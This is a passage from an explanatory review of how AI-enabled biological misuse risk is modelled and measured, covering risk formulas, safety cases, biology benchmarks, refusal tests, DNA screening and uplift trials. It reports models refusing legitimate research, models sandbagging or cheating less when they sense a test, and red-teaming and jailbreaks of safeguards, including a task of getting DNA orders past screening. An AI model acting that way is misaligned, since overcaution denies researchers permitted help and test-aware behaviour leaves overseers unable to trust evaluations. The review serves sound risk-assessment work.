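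Less of the increase comes from the laboratory study than the framing suggests. If only the number that the study would measure changes, with the success rate of STEM graduates rising from 1% to 11%, the annual probability rises to 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the success rate of PhDs, multiply that of the third group by ten, and double the share of non-PhDs who are willing to try. Without that last assumption the total would be 0.69%, so greater willingness accounts for nearly half of the rise. Sandbrink's point about attacks that look easier makes the assumption about willingness a reasonable guess, but neither study would test it.

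The planning threshold, however, doesn't change any number in the table. More people of ordinary ability would now get through the laboratory stage, which should lower the average operational success rate, but he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this.

Adding the study's ten points directly to the success rate may also overstate AI's effect. The study would pay participants to keep working for three months, but he estimates that only about a third of real attackers who start would last that long. A ten-point gain among people who persist would mean a smaller gain among everyone who tries, unless AI also made people persist longer or helped the most persistent ones by much more than ten points.

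A third threshold covers AI that helps to identify a new virus capable of causing a pandemic. With this threshold added, the chance that a release spreads widely rises to 30% and the average death toll rises to 10 million. The annual probability rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year.

### Why the hand calculation differs from the simulation

Righetti used a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs. Each run drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, as the DHS assessment did, and multiplied them. The published figure is the median result, and the 5th and 95th percentiles give the 90% interval.

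He gave most inputs a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be above the central estimate by a given factor, such as ten, as below it by the same factor. This distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. For example, five runs that gave 100, 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 60,000 deaths would have a median of 2,000 but a mean of 14,520.

The rounded table appears to mix medians and means. The attempt rate for PhDs has a range of 0.03 to 3, and a lognormal with that range has its median at 0.3, the figure in the table. The range for deaths, 0.1 million to 10 million, would put the median at 1 million, so the table's 2.5 million is much more like a mean. Using 1 million in the hand calculation gives 1,600 and 11,400 deaths, much closer to the published 2,000 and 14,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from rounding and from adding three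 groups together, since the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

The published figures are medians of the simulated annual toll, but "expected deaths" normally means the mean, which is the average over all possibilities weighted by their likelihood. Fitting a lognormal to the published intervals gives means of roughly 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year for the baseline and 60,000 to 80,000 with AI. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether the annual chance is 0.02% or 1.4% should bet using the mean, which is about 0.4% rather than 0.15%. With AI, the mean is about 3%. These reconstructions are rough and depend heavily on the upper tails, where there is the least evidence, but they all indicate that the published numbers, read as averages, are too low for the uncertainty he reports. He values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and compares this sum with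 OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but 12,000 is the difference between two medians.

### Which inputs matter most

Righetti attributes the wide intervals to two inputs: how many PhDs would attempt an attack, and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. The ranges he gives for PhDs support this. Their attempt rate spans a factor of 100, their number and their laboratory success rate a factor of ten each, the chance of an epidemic a factor of four, and operational success a factor of 2.5. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, each contributes to the uncertainty in their product in proportion to the square of its range's width on a log scale. On that basis, the attempt rate accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty over whether a PhD will cause an epidemic, and laboratory success for about 15%. A perfect laboratory study would therefore leave most of that uncertainty, though it could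 still change the central estimate substantially.

The inputs also reinforce one another. When he raised only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When he made both changes, they passed 100,000.

The assumed attempt rates affect relative and absolute uplift differently. If PhDs were no more inclined to attack than other STEM graduates are today, the hand calculation would give a baseline of 0.05%, rising to 0.9% with AI. Relative uplift would increase from 7-fold to 17-fold because the baseline would be lower, while absolute uplift would shrink slightly.

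A reader who took the mislabelled operational parameter for the share caught would get a plausible baseline of 0.18%, but 2.7% with AI instead of 1.1%. The figure with AI is too high because the mistake greatly raises novices' estimated chance of success, and there are so many of them.

### When the steps are correlated

As with the precautions in Fouchier's laboratory, multiplying the success rates of an attacker's steps assumes that the steps are independent, and for people they rarely are. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 100 able people who each have a 50% chance of passing each of two steps, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. The average pass rate at each step is 5.9%, so multiplying the averages predicts that three or four people will pass both. About 25 would actually pass both, nearly all of them from the able group.

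The correct calculation uses a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{laboratory}) \times P(\text{operations} \mid \text{laboratory})$$

Several reviewers of an early draft made this point, and Righetti responded by raising his estimate of operational success for novices above the roughly 20% that his methods suggested for the general population. He made the adjustment by judgement instead of adding a correlation to the model. This keeps the model simple but may explain why three different values appear. It is hard to know how large the adjustment should be. If people get through the laboratory stage mostly by luck, it should be close to zero. One reviewer pointed out that a person who handles the science well "may be terrible at operational security issues", and another found the two steps too intertwined to estimate separately.

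Skill and intent may also be linked, since people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. The model accounts for this only by using a different attempt rate for each of its three groups. Within a group, skill doesn't affect the modeled likelihood that someone will attempt an attack.

If making a virus is easier than experts think, it is probably easier for all three groups. Drawing the groups' success rates independently in the simulation leaves out this correlation. A high value for one group can then offset a low value for another, which makes the final range too narrow.

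### What the reviewers estimated

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti picked the experts partly for their differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning, spent about five hours on the task and gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every parameter. They then saw the result their inputs implied and could give a different final estimate. They could revise again after reading one another's answers.

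| | Baseline | With both AI thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, Righetti | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] |
| Annual probability, all reviewers | 0.1% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.1–3.3%] |
| Annual probability, experts only | 0.2% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.08–4.3%] |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |
| Deaths a year, all reviewers | 2,000 [100–68,000] | 8,000 [550–250,000] |
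| Deaths a year, experts only | 5,000 [58–237,000] | 7,000 [500–550,000] |

The reviewers expected AI to make less difference than he did. The median expert thought the number of people capable of such an attack would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas he estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The median superforecaster was more worried about intent than he was, and put the attempt rate among STEM graduates at about three times his estimate.

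The similar medians are only weak support for the model, because the reviewers saw his numbers before giving their own. He acknowledges that he traded independence for better-informed answers. The brackets also hide a lot of disagreement. Each shows the median reviewer's 5th and 95th percentiles, but for several parameters some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, and two thought the opposite. One did not believe AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people expect.

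### A general method, tried first on cyberattacks

Righetti combined his evidence largely by personal judgement, and for only one scenario. In December 2025, SaferAI proposed a more standard procedure, meant to work for several kinds of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in six steps.

The analyst starts by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method, that together represent a large part of the risk. The next step is to write each scenario as a product of four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful one. With $n$ attackers making $f$ attempts each, stage probabilities $p_j$ and damage $D$, the annual risk is

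$$n \times f \times \prod_j p_j \times D$$

The analyst then estimates all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline. The fourth step is to choose indicators of how much a model could help, such as its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems). In the fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that reached a given level on those indicators. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates, sampling across experts as well as factors, so that disagreement between experts widens the range of results.

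The fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, in which experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again before the organisers combine the results. Each answer consists of a most likely value and a range. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, Murray and colleagues also try using LLMs as additional estimators, after comparing the LLMs' answers with those of human experts. This could make frequent updates practical. However, an LLM's agreement with the experts is not independent confirmation, because it has learned from much the same literature as they have.

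They developed the method on cyberattacks, where AI is already increasing the risk and damage is easy to express in dollars. Cyberattacks are also common. Murray and colleagues note that Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to study the stages at which it helps attackers most. A model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage will look wrong within a year or two if losses stay flat. Models of biological risk can't be checked this way. The absence of attacks does set an upper limit on the risk, as they point out, but for lone attackers and epidemics that limit is the very loose 6% a year calculated earlier.

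They believe that careful ranges and simulation can support overall conclusions with high confidence. That seems too optimistic for biological misuse. A simulation carries forward the uncertainty that experts put into it, but it can't show that they were all overconfident or that the list of scenarios left out the one that will happen. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose approach they also discuss, use less precision, sorting likelihood and severity into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands are less useful for comparing two safeguards, but they suit inputs that are uncertain by a factor of 100.

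### From benchmark scores to risk

Companies test every new model on benchmarks but can't convene an expert panel each time, so a fixed rule for converting scores into risk would be valuable. In an earlier paper from 2025, Murray and other co-authors tried to build one for cyberattacks. They used the same protocol to ask experts how performance on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, relates to real-world risk.

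Suppose, as an invented example, that experts judge that attackers complete a certain stage 20% of the time without AI, 25% with a model that solves half of the benchmark's tasks, and 40% with one that solves nearly all of them. When a new model scores between those two, the analyst can use the rule to estimate a probability for the stage, enter it into the chain and update the risk estimate immediately.

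The rule is still a set of opinions about what a score means, however precise the score is. It also stops being informative once AI models reach the top of the benchmark, because two models that both solve every task may differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are imperfect measures and that a single score can reflect several different abilities. Righetti's thresholds avoid part of the problem because they refer to what people achieve with an AI system rather than what the system answers on its own, but somebody has to run a trial lasting months before the result can go into the risk model.

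### Adding safeguards to the calculation

The models above estimate the risk from an AI system that answers every question. In practice, companies train their AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, and they block or ban users who keep making them. The relevant risk for a release decision is the one that remains after such safeguards, called the residual risk.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company might estimate it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical company and covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Its central idea is to measure safeguards by how long it takes to get past them, because some attackers will give up before they succeed.

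The company first has specialists write a representative set of the harmful requests an attacker would need to make. It then pays a red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, to get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's), and the company records how long each success took. If a red-team member does something that would have got a real user banned, the company adds the time it would take to get a new account. The results form a curve showing how much time an attacker would lose for any number of requests.

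To turn the curve into a risk, let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year and $D$ the expected damage from a successful one. Let $f_T(t)$ describe how attackers differ in the time $t$ they are willing to invest, and let $p(t)$ be the chance of success after that much time. The annual risk is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^{\infty} p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

The company calculates $R$ with the protected AI system available, and again with no such system, using a different success curve $p(t)$ for each. The difference is the uplift:

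$$U = R_{\text{protected}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

(The printed formula for the case without AI contains the curve for the unprotected system, apparently by mistake.) The red team's results supply the curve for the protected system. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per unit of time, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ without safeguards and $r/Q + E(r)$ with them, where $E(r)$ is the time lost in getting past the safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress but makes it later:

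$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In a hypothetical case, attackers lose two months to the safeguards for every month of useful help, so three months of effort with the protected system are worth one month with the unprotected system.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
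|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 20% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.23% | 1.85% | 0.70% |

If there is one attempt every ten years and each success kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 23 deaths a year without AI, 185 with the unprotected system and 70 with the protected one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 162 deaths a year to 47. Even the protected system triples the expected toll, mostly because of the few attackers willing to spend a year.

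The benefit of delay depends on how quickly attackers give up, which Righetti tried to estimate with his drop-out curve. By that curve, a safeguard that stretched three months of work to nine would cut the share of attackers who persist to the end from about a third to a ninth.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning that a company can choose its numbers so that errors overstate the risk. They assume that:

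- nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of effort
- the number of attempts a year is fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over time
- attempts are independent of one another
- AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes
- attackers make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not there are safeguards
- attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more

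Some of these assumptions are easy to make conservative. For example, a company can set the daily number of requests to the most an attacker could use. The fixed number of attempts is harder to make conservative. In Righetti's scenario, greater willingness to try produced nearly half of the rise in risk. A company that used today's rate of attempts would miss that part of the rise, and to be safe it would have to guess how many more people a capable AI system might tempt. The assumption about time is also doubtful, because AI might let a novice do something they could never have done without it, however long they had, or might make a successful attack deadlier.

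Like the DHS event tree, the calculation ignores the possibility that attackers will switch to another option. If another company's model has weaker safeguards, the first company's uplift may be close to zero while the total risk stays as high as before.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that too many cautious choices would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They find it useful partly because it can show how risk would change after a release. In one simulation, somebody discovers a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards, and everyone gains access to it. The risk takes time to rise because attackers still need months to finish their work. With the example settings, it crosses the company's limit after three months, so a company that promised to fix the problem or restrict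 access within one month would act in time. The promise would help much less against an attack that needed only a few days of help, a case they leave to future work.

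## Tests of AI systems and their safeguards

To use any of these risk models, an analyst needs estimates of how much an AI system could help an attacker and how well its safeguards would hold. Researchers can test both directly, so they have far more data on them than on attackers' intentions. But a test measures performance on a fixed set of tasks, and inferring a probability of harm from that performance requires further argument.

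### How a biology benchmark is built

Benchmark designers decide which abilities would matter to an attacker, write tasks that require them and set the rules for marking answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) organises its questions around the tasks involved in an attack. Designers often also give the benchmark tasks to human specialists, whose results form an expert baseline. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 60% is good or poor.

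The Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test. The questions are about laboratory troubleshooting, so they come closer to testing tacit knowledge than a textbook exam does.

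In early VCT results, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist, according to a talk summarised in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025). Several other models had beaten most of the experts by the time the test came out. Companies still use VCT, and it was among the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026.

VCT tests whether a model can answer questions, whereas ABC-Bench (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can do some of the work. The team gave eight models a computer with biology software and asked them to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, get a DNA order past a supplier's screening, and write code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. A program marked the answers and gave partial credit for each criterion met. The team withheld the prompt for the screening task.

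For the baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. Together they spent 175 hours on the tasks.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Range of the models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70–1.00 |
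| Getting past screening | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39–0.78 (four models; the rest refused all or nearly all attempts) |
| Robot code | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51–1.00 |

Every agent with a score beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the median was easy to beat. The published mean and percentile ranks for the DNA design task imply that about seven of the 12 experts scored zero or nearly zero, four scored about 0.75, and one got everything right. The median expert therefore scored roughly zero, and two models that averaged about 0.7 did worse than five of the 12 experts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format probably lowered the experts' scores. A biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool instead of writing a program, and some of the experts lost marks through coding errors.

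Partial credit makes the scores harder to interpret. An average of 0.75 could mean that three answers in four were perfect, or that every answer had a fault that would have ruined the experiment. An average is also a poor measure of what a persistent user could achieve. A model that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but this helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked.

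### What high and low scores mean for risk

A test task is usually easier than the real step it represents, because its designers state the problem clearly and nobody has to find materials or do anything by hand. If a model fails the task, it probably can't help much with the real step, but a model that passes may still be of little help because the test may leave out the difficult part.

In an invented example, a tester thinks a new model is equally likely to give an attacker substantial help or not. Of the models that would help, 99% pass the test. When the test is new, 20% of those that wouldn't help also pass. A fail then lowers the probability of substantial help from 50% to about 1%, and a pass raises it to 83%. Two years later, models have improved, and 95% of those that wouldn't help also pass. A pass now raises the probability from 50% to only 51%.

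A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the evaluations of eight AI companies and found that all the published biology benchmarks had saturated quickly, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says the implications for real risk are uncertain because benchmarks leave out much real-world complexity. One sign of the gap between benchmark scores and real risk is a controlled laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall uplift, cited in *BioTIER* by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026).

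Companies can therefore no longer point to low scores to show that their best models are safe. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It calls this level CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

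For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, part of the evidence on the higher threshold came from an exercise with specialists. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two problems, about bacteriophages or rare-earth elements, and graders then marked their reports. Anthropic's results, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, include:

- No report from this or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
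- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.
- The model overestimated how novel its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

This exercise is closer to real research than a multiple-choice test, and the feasibility scores leave plenty of room for improvement. The time saved is weaker evidence because it rests on graders' estimates. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't reach CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. He calls such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes" and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

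*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, considers benchmarks alongside trials with people, DNA screening results and companies' safety frameworks. That breadth is useful because a benchmark covers only part of a route to harm. ABC-Bench, for instance, covers three steps that an agent can largely complete by writing code. An analyst could use its scores to help estimate a few of the probabilities in a risk chain, but they don't measure intent, money or manual skill.

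*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for more precise threat models and for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions. Harder questions would make it possible to distinguish the best models again for a while, but they alone would not meet these needs.

### Why a score may be wrong

Even as a measure of capability, a score can be too high or too low. It will be too high if the test questions have leaked into the model's training text. A model that can answer half of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them, will score about 65%. Leaks make a test saturate sooner and produce false alarms. Scores that are too low are more dangerous for safety decisions, because they can make a capable model look harmless.

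The most common cause of a low score is weak elicitation, meaning the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it could. In the ABC-Bench study, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote robot scripts that assembled DNA correctly in all three real laboratory experiments, a better success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because a person ran each script and returned the error messages to the model until the code worked. In simulation, the model had to check its own work and often didn't do so thoroughly.

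Refusals also make capability harder to measure. ABC-Bench leaves refused attempts out of its averages, so three models that refused every attempt at the screening task have no score for it. To measure what such a model could do, a company has to test a version without safeguards, which outside researchers often can't get.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But it reported that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

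According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. To sandbag, or deliberately underperform, a model would also have to suspect that it is being tested.

Two analyses posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 examined whether recent models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. The other analysis, cheema's *Anthropic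 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), concerns Anthropic's own audit, in which suspicion of a test appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or of whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

Sandbagging could undermine the finding that current models have not reached CB-2, because that finding relies on models doing poorly. It doesn't cast doubt on the finding that they have reached CB-1, since sandbagging can't explain a high score. Tests of safeguards could also be distorted if a model refuses more often when it thinks it is being tested.

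### Refusals and blocked research

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER to measure whether models answer dangerous questions and whether they refuse harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 for ordinary users and answer the other 144, some of which were deliberately written to be close to the boundary between the two groups. The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models.

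The rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate but also blocked the most harmless questions. It answered only 76.3% of them, whereas most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between harmless and harmful questions, so a biologist working on an unrelated subject would see far fewer of them.

These rates can change within weeks. When the team repeated the test in July 2026 on four models, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20 fell from 80% to 68%. An average can also hide a serious gap. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one subject, which the researchers do not name. Someone who needs help only with that subject would gain a lot even from a model with an excellent overall score.

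BioTIER records whether an answer contains what the user asked for, but not whether the answer is correct. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audited 32 models on requests related to toxin design, using software predictions as a proxy for whether the output might be functional. Refusal rates did not predict the estimated risk, which depended mainly on how capable the model was at biological design. A model that rarely refuses but produces biological nonsense may pose less risk than a capable one that refuses most of the time.

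Hidden hazards are harder for AI systems to judge than direct questions. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 16 combinations of model and agent software refused 7% to 74% of 61 legitimate research tasks and 1% to 62% of 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Many refused the legitimate work at least as often as the hazardous work. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he finished the checking by hand.

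Because attackers are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block many honest users for each attacker. If one in a million biology conversations came from an attacker, a filter that wrongly stopped 1% of the others would block about 10,000 legitimate conversations for each attacker. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, across all subjects, and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology. Vetted organisations can apply for the Mythos version, which has looser restrictions.

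### Measuring uplift with the safeguards on

A 95% refusal rate may reduce uplift by less than 95%, because an attacker can ask again. The safety-case calculation depends on how much time the repeated attempts take. Which safeguard caused the refusals also matters, because a company may rely on several.

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes to measure how benchmark results change once safeguards are in place, and to credit each safeguard separately. "Uplift" here means a change in test results compared with a stated form of access, not an improvement in what a person can do. One of the main measures is selectivity, $S$, the percentage of dual-use prompts that the system stops or modifies minus the percentage of matching harmless prompts that it treats in the same way. It divides into two parts:

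$$S = S_{\text{provider}} + \Delta S_{\text{filter}}$$

The first part comes from refusals by the provider's own system, and the second is whatever an added filter contributes.

Mahato tested six combinations of a model and an added filter. The two that passed both used Claude Opus 4.5. They stopped all 47 dual-use prompts, but also 21 and 23 of the 47 harmless ones, giving selectivities of 55 and 51 percentage points. Opus alone scored 55, so one filter did not change selectivity and the other lowered it by four points. Testing only the complete system would have made both filters look effective. Because Opus refused every dual-use prompt itself, the experiment could not show how the filters would handle one that got through.

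The two combinations passed because Mahato had set the limit on blocked work using ordinary biology tasks, and they interfered with less than 4% of those. When he tried them on 104 new pairs of harmless and adversarial questions, they interfered with 30% and 40% of the harmless ones, above his limit of 20%.

Some safeguards add a warning or remove part of an answer instead of refusing. Mahato used other AI models to judge whether the dangerous content was gone, after testing whether they could recognise edits that made an answer more or less useful. They were right only 36% to 59% of the time, below the 90% he had required. He therefore does not claim that the safeguards removed dangerous content or reduced biological risk.

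### Software that screens DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening is a safeguard outside the AI system. Suppliers' software usually compares an ordered sequence with known sequences of concern. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this kind of screening as a limited rule-out test. It works for known threats and their close variants, but an order that resembles nothing in the database passes whether or not it is dangerous.

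AI design tools can produce proteins that differ from any known sequence. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a test of whether updated screening software still recognises altered proteins of concern. The lead author works at Microsoft, and others work for DNA suppliers and screening tool developers. The researchers ran four tools on 5,505 sequences, mostly AI-altered versions of proteins of concern, and 1,036 harmless ones. They also varied sequence length, because short sequences contain less information.

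Two of the tools reliably detected altered sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. In a 2024 framework, the US government had asked for detection at 200 nucleotides. A third tool missed too many hazardous sequences and a fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

Wittmann and colleagues summarise performance with Matthews's correlation coefficient, which combines the numbers of true positives ($TP$), true negatives ($TN$), false positives ($FP$) and false negatives ($FN$):

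$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect tool and about 0 for one that guesses. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8. The coefficient treats missed hazards and false alarms alike, so it doesn't show which error a tool makes more often. In a hypothetical test with 100 hazardous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that misses 40 hazards and raises eight false alarms scores 0.55, the same as one that misses eight hazards and raises 40 false alarms, though the two would cause a supplier very different problems. The actual test set was also mostly hazardous, whereas nearly all real orders are harmless, so the coefficient is a poor guide to how many false alarms a supplier would face.

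The study included only altered sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged at full length, so its results show whether detection survives when sequences are shorter, not how often the tools detect AI-altered proteins overall. It also relied on software predictions that the altered proteins would probably still function. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins was somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that current design tools may not be able to alter a protein enough to escape updated screening while keeping it functional. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve, and they know of no ready-to-use tool that screens orders by predicted function.

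### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download a model and run it. Test results for a company's online service don't apply to a downloaded model, because many of the service's safeguards run on the company's servers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose, for example, the share of refusals made by Google's interface instead of the model jumped from 0% to almost 100%. Downloaded weights don't include that kind of filter, and their publisher can't ban users or watch for suspicious requests.

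A downloadable model keeps the tendency to refuse that it learned in training, but users can weaken that tendency by retraining the model. Even before any retraining, the best downloadable model in BioTIER refused only 47% of the requests it should have refused. If somebody finds a flaw, the company can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. Liu and colleagues stress this point, and one of the downloadable models they tested, Kimi K2.5, beat the median expert on all three tasks. For downloadable models, analysts should estimate residual risk from what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

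Attackers can also switch to a downloadable model when a protected one refuses. The most permissive model in BioTIER is downloadable, and it answered 379 of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues note that downloadable models are still less capable than the best closed ones but are steadily improving. DNA screening doesn't depend on which model a customer used, so it still offers some protection when an attacker needs to order DNA.

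## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Benchmarks test AI models on their own, so measuring uplift requires trials with people. Researchers give some participants access to AI, withhold it from others and compare their results. Most of these trials have used written plans or test questions, and only a few have had participants work in a laboratory.

### Why random assignment isolates the effect of AI

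When a random draw decides who gets the AI, neither skill nor motivation can affect which group a person is in. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would be easier but much less informative, because the users might be more skilled or motivated to begin with and would then do better even if the AI were useless. Randomly drawn groups will still differ somewhat by luck, but statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

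Let $Y_1$ be how well a person would do with AI, and $Y_0$ how well the same person would do without it. Nobody can observe both, because one person can't attempt a task for the first time twice. But after a random draw, each group's average is an unbiased estimate of how all the participants would have done under that condition. The difference between the averages therefore estimates the average uplift:

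$$\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no AI}} \approx E[Y_1 - Y_0]$$

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if researchers keep the groups as assigned. If frustrated people drop out of one group more often than the other, those who remain are no longer comparable, so careful researchers count dropouts as failures. Researchers also have to keep the control group from using AI, and the people who judge the results shouldn't know which group each result came from. Participants always know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try.

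### Written plans and test questions

In one of the first trials, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the LLM made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial of early 2024, from which Walsh took his numbers, had no statistically significant result either. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it, and the gap for students was 0.25 points. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the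 models are obsolete and trials this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

AI developers have since reported larger gains. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The paper notes that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. In a later Anthropic trial, people with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 such specialists, those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for the internet group, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

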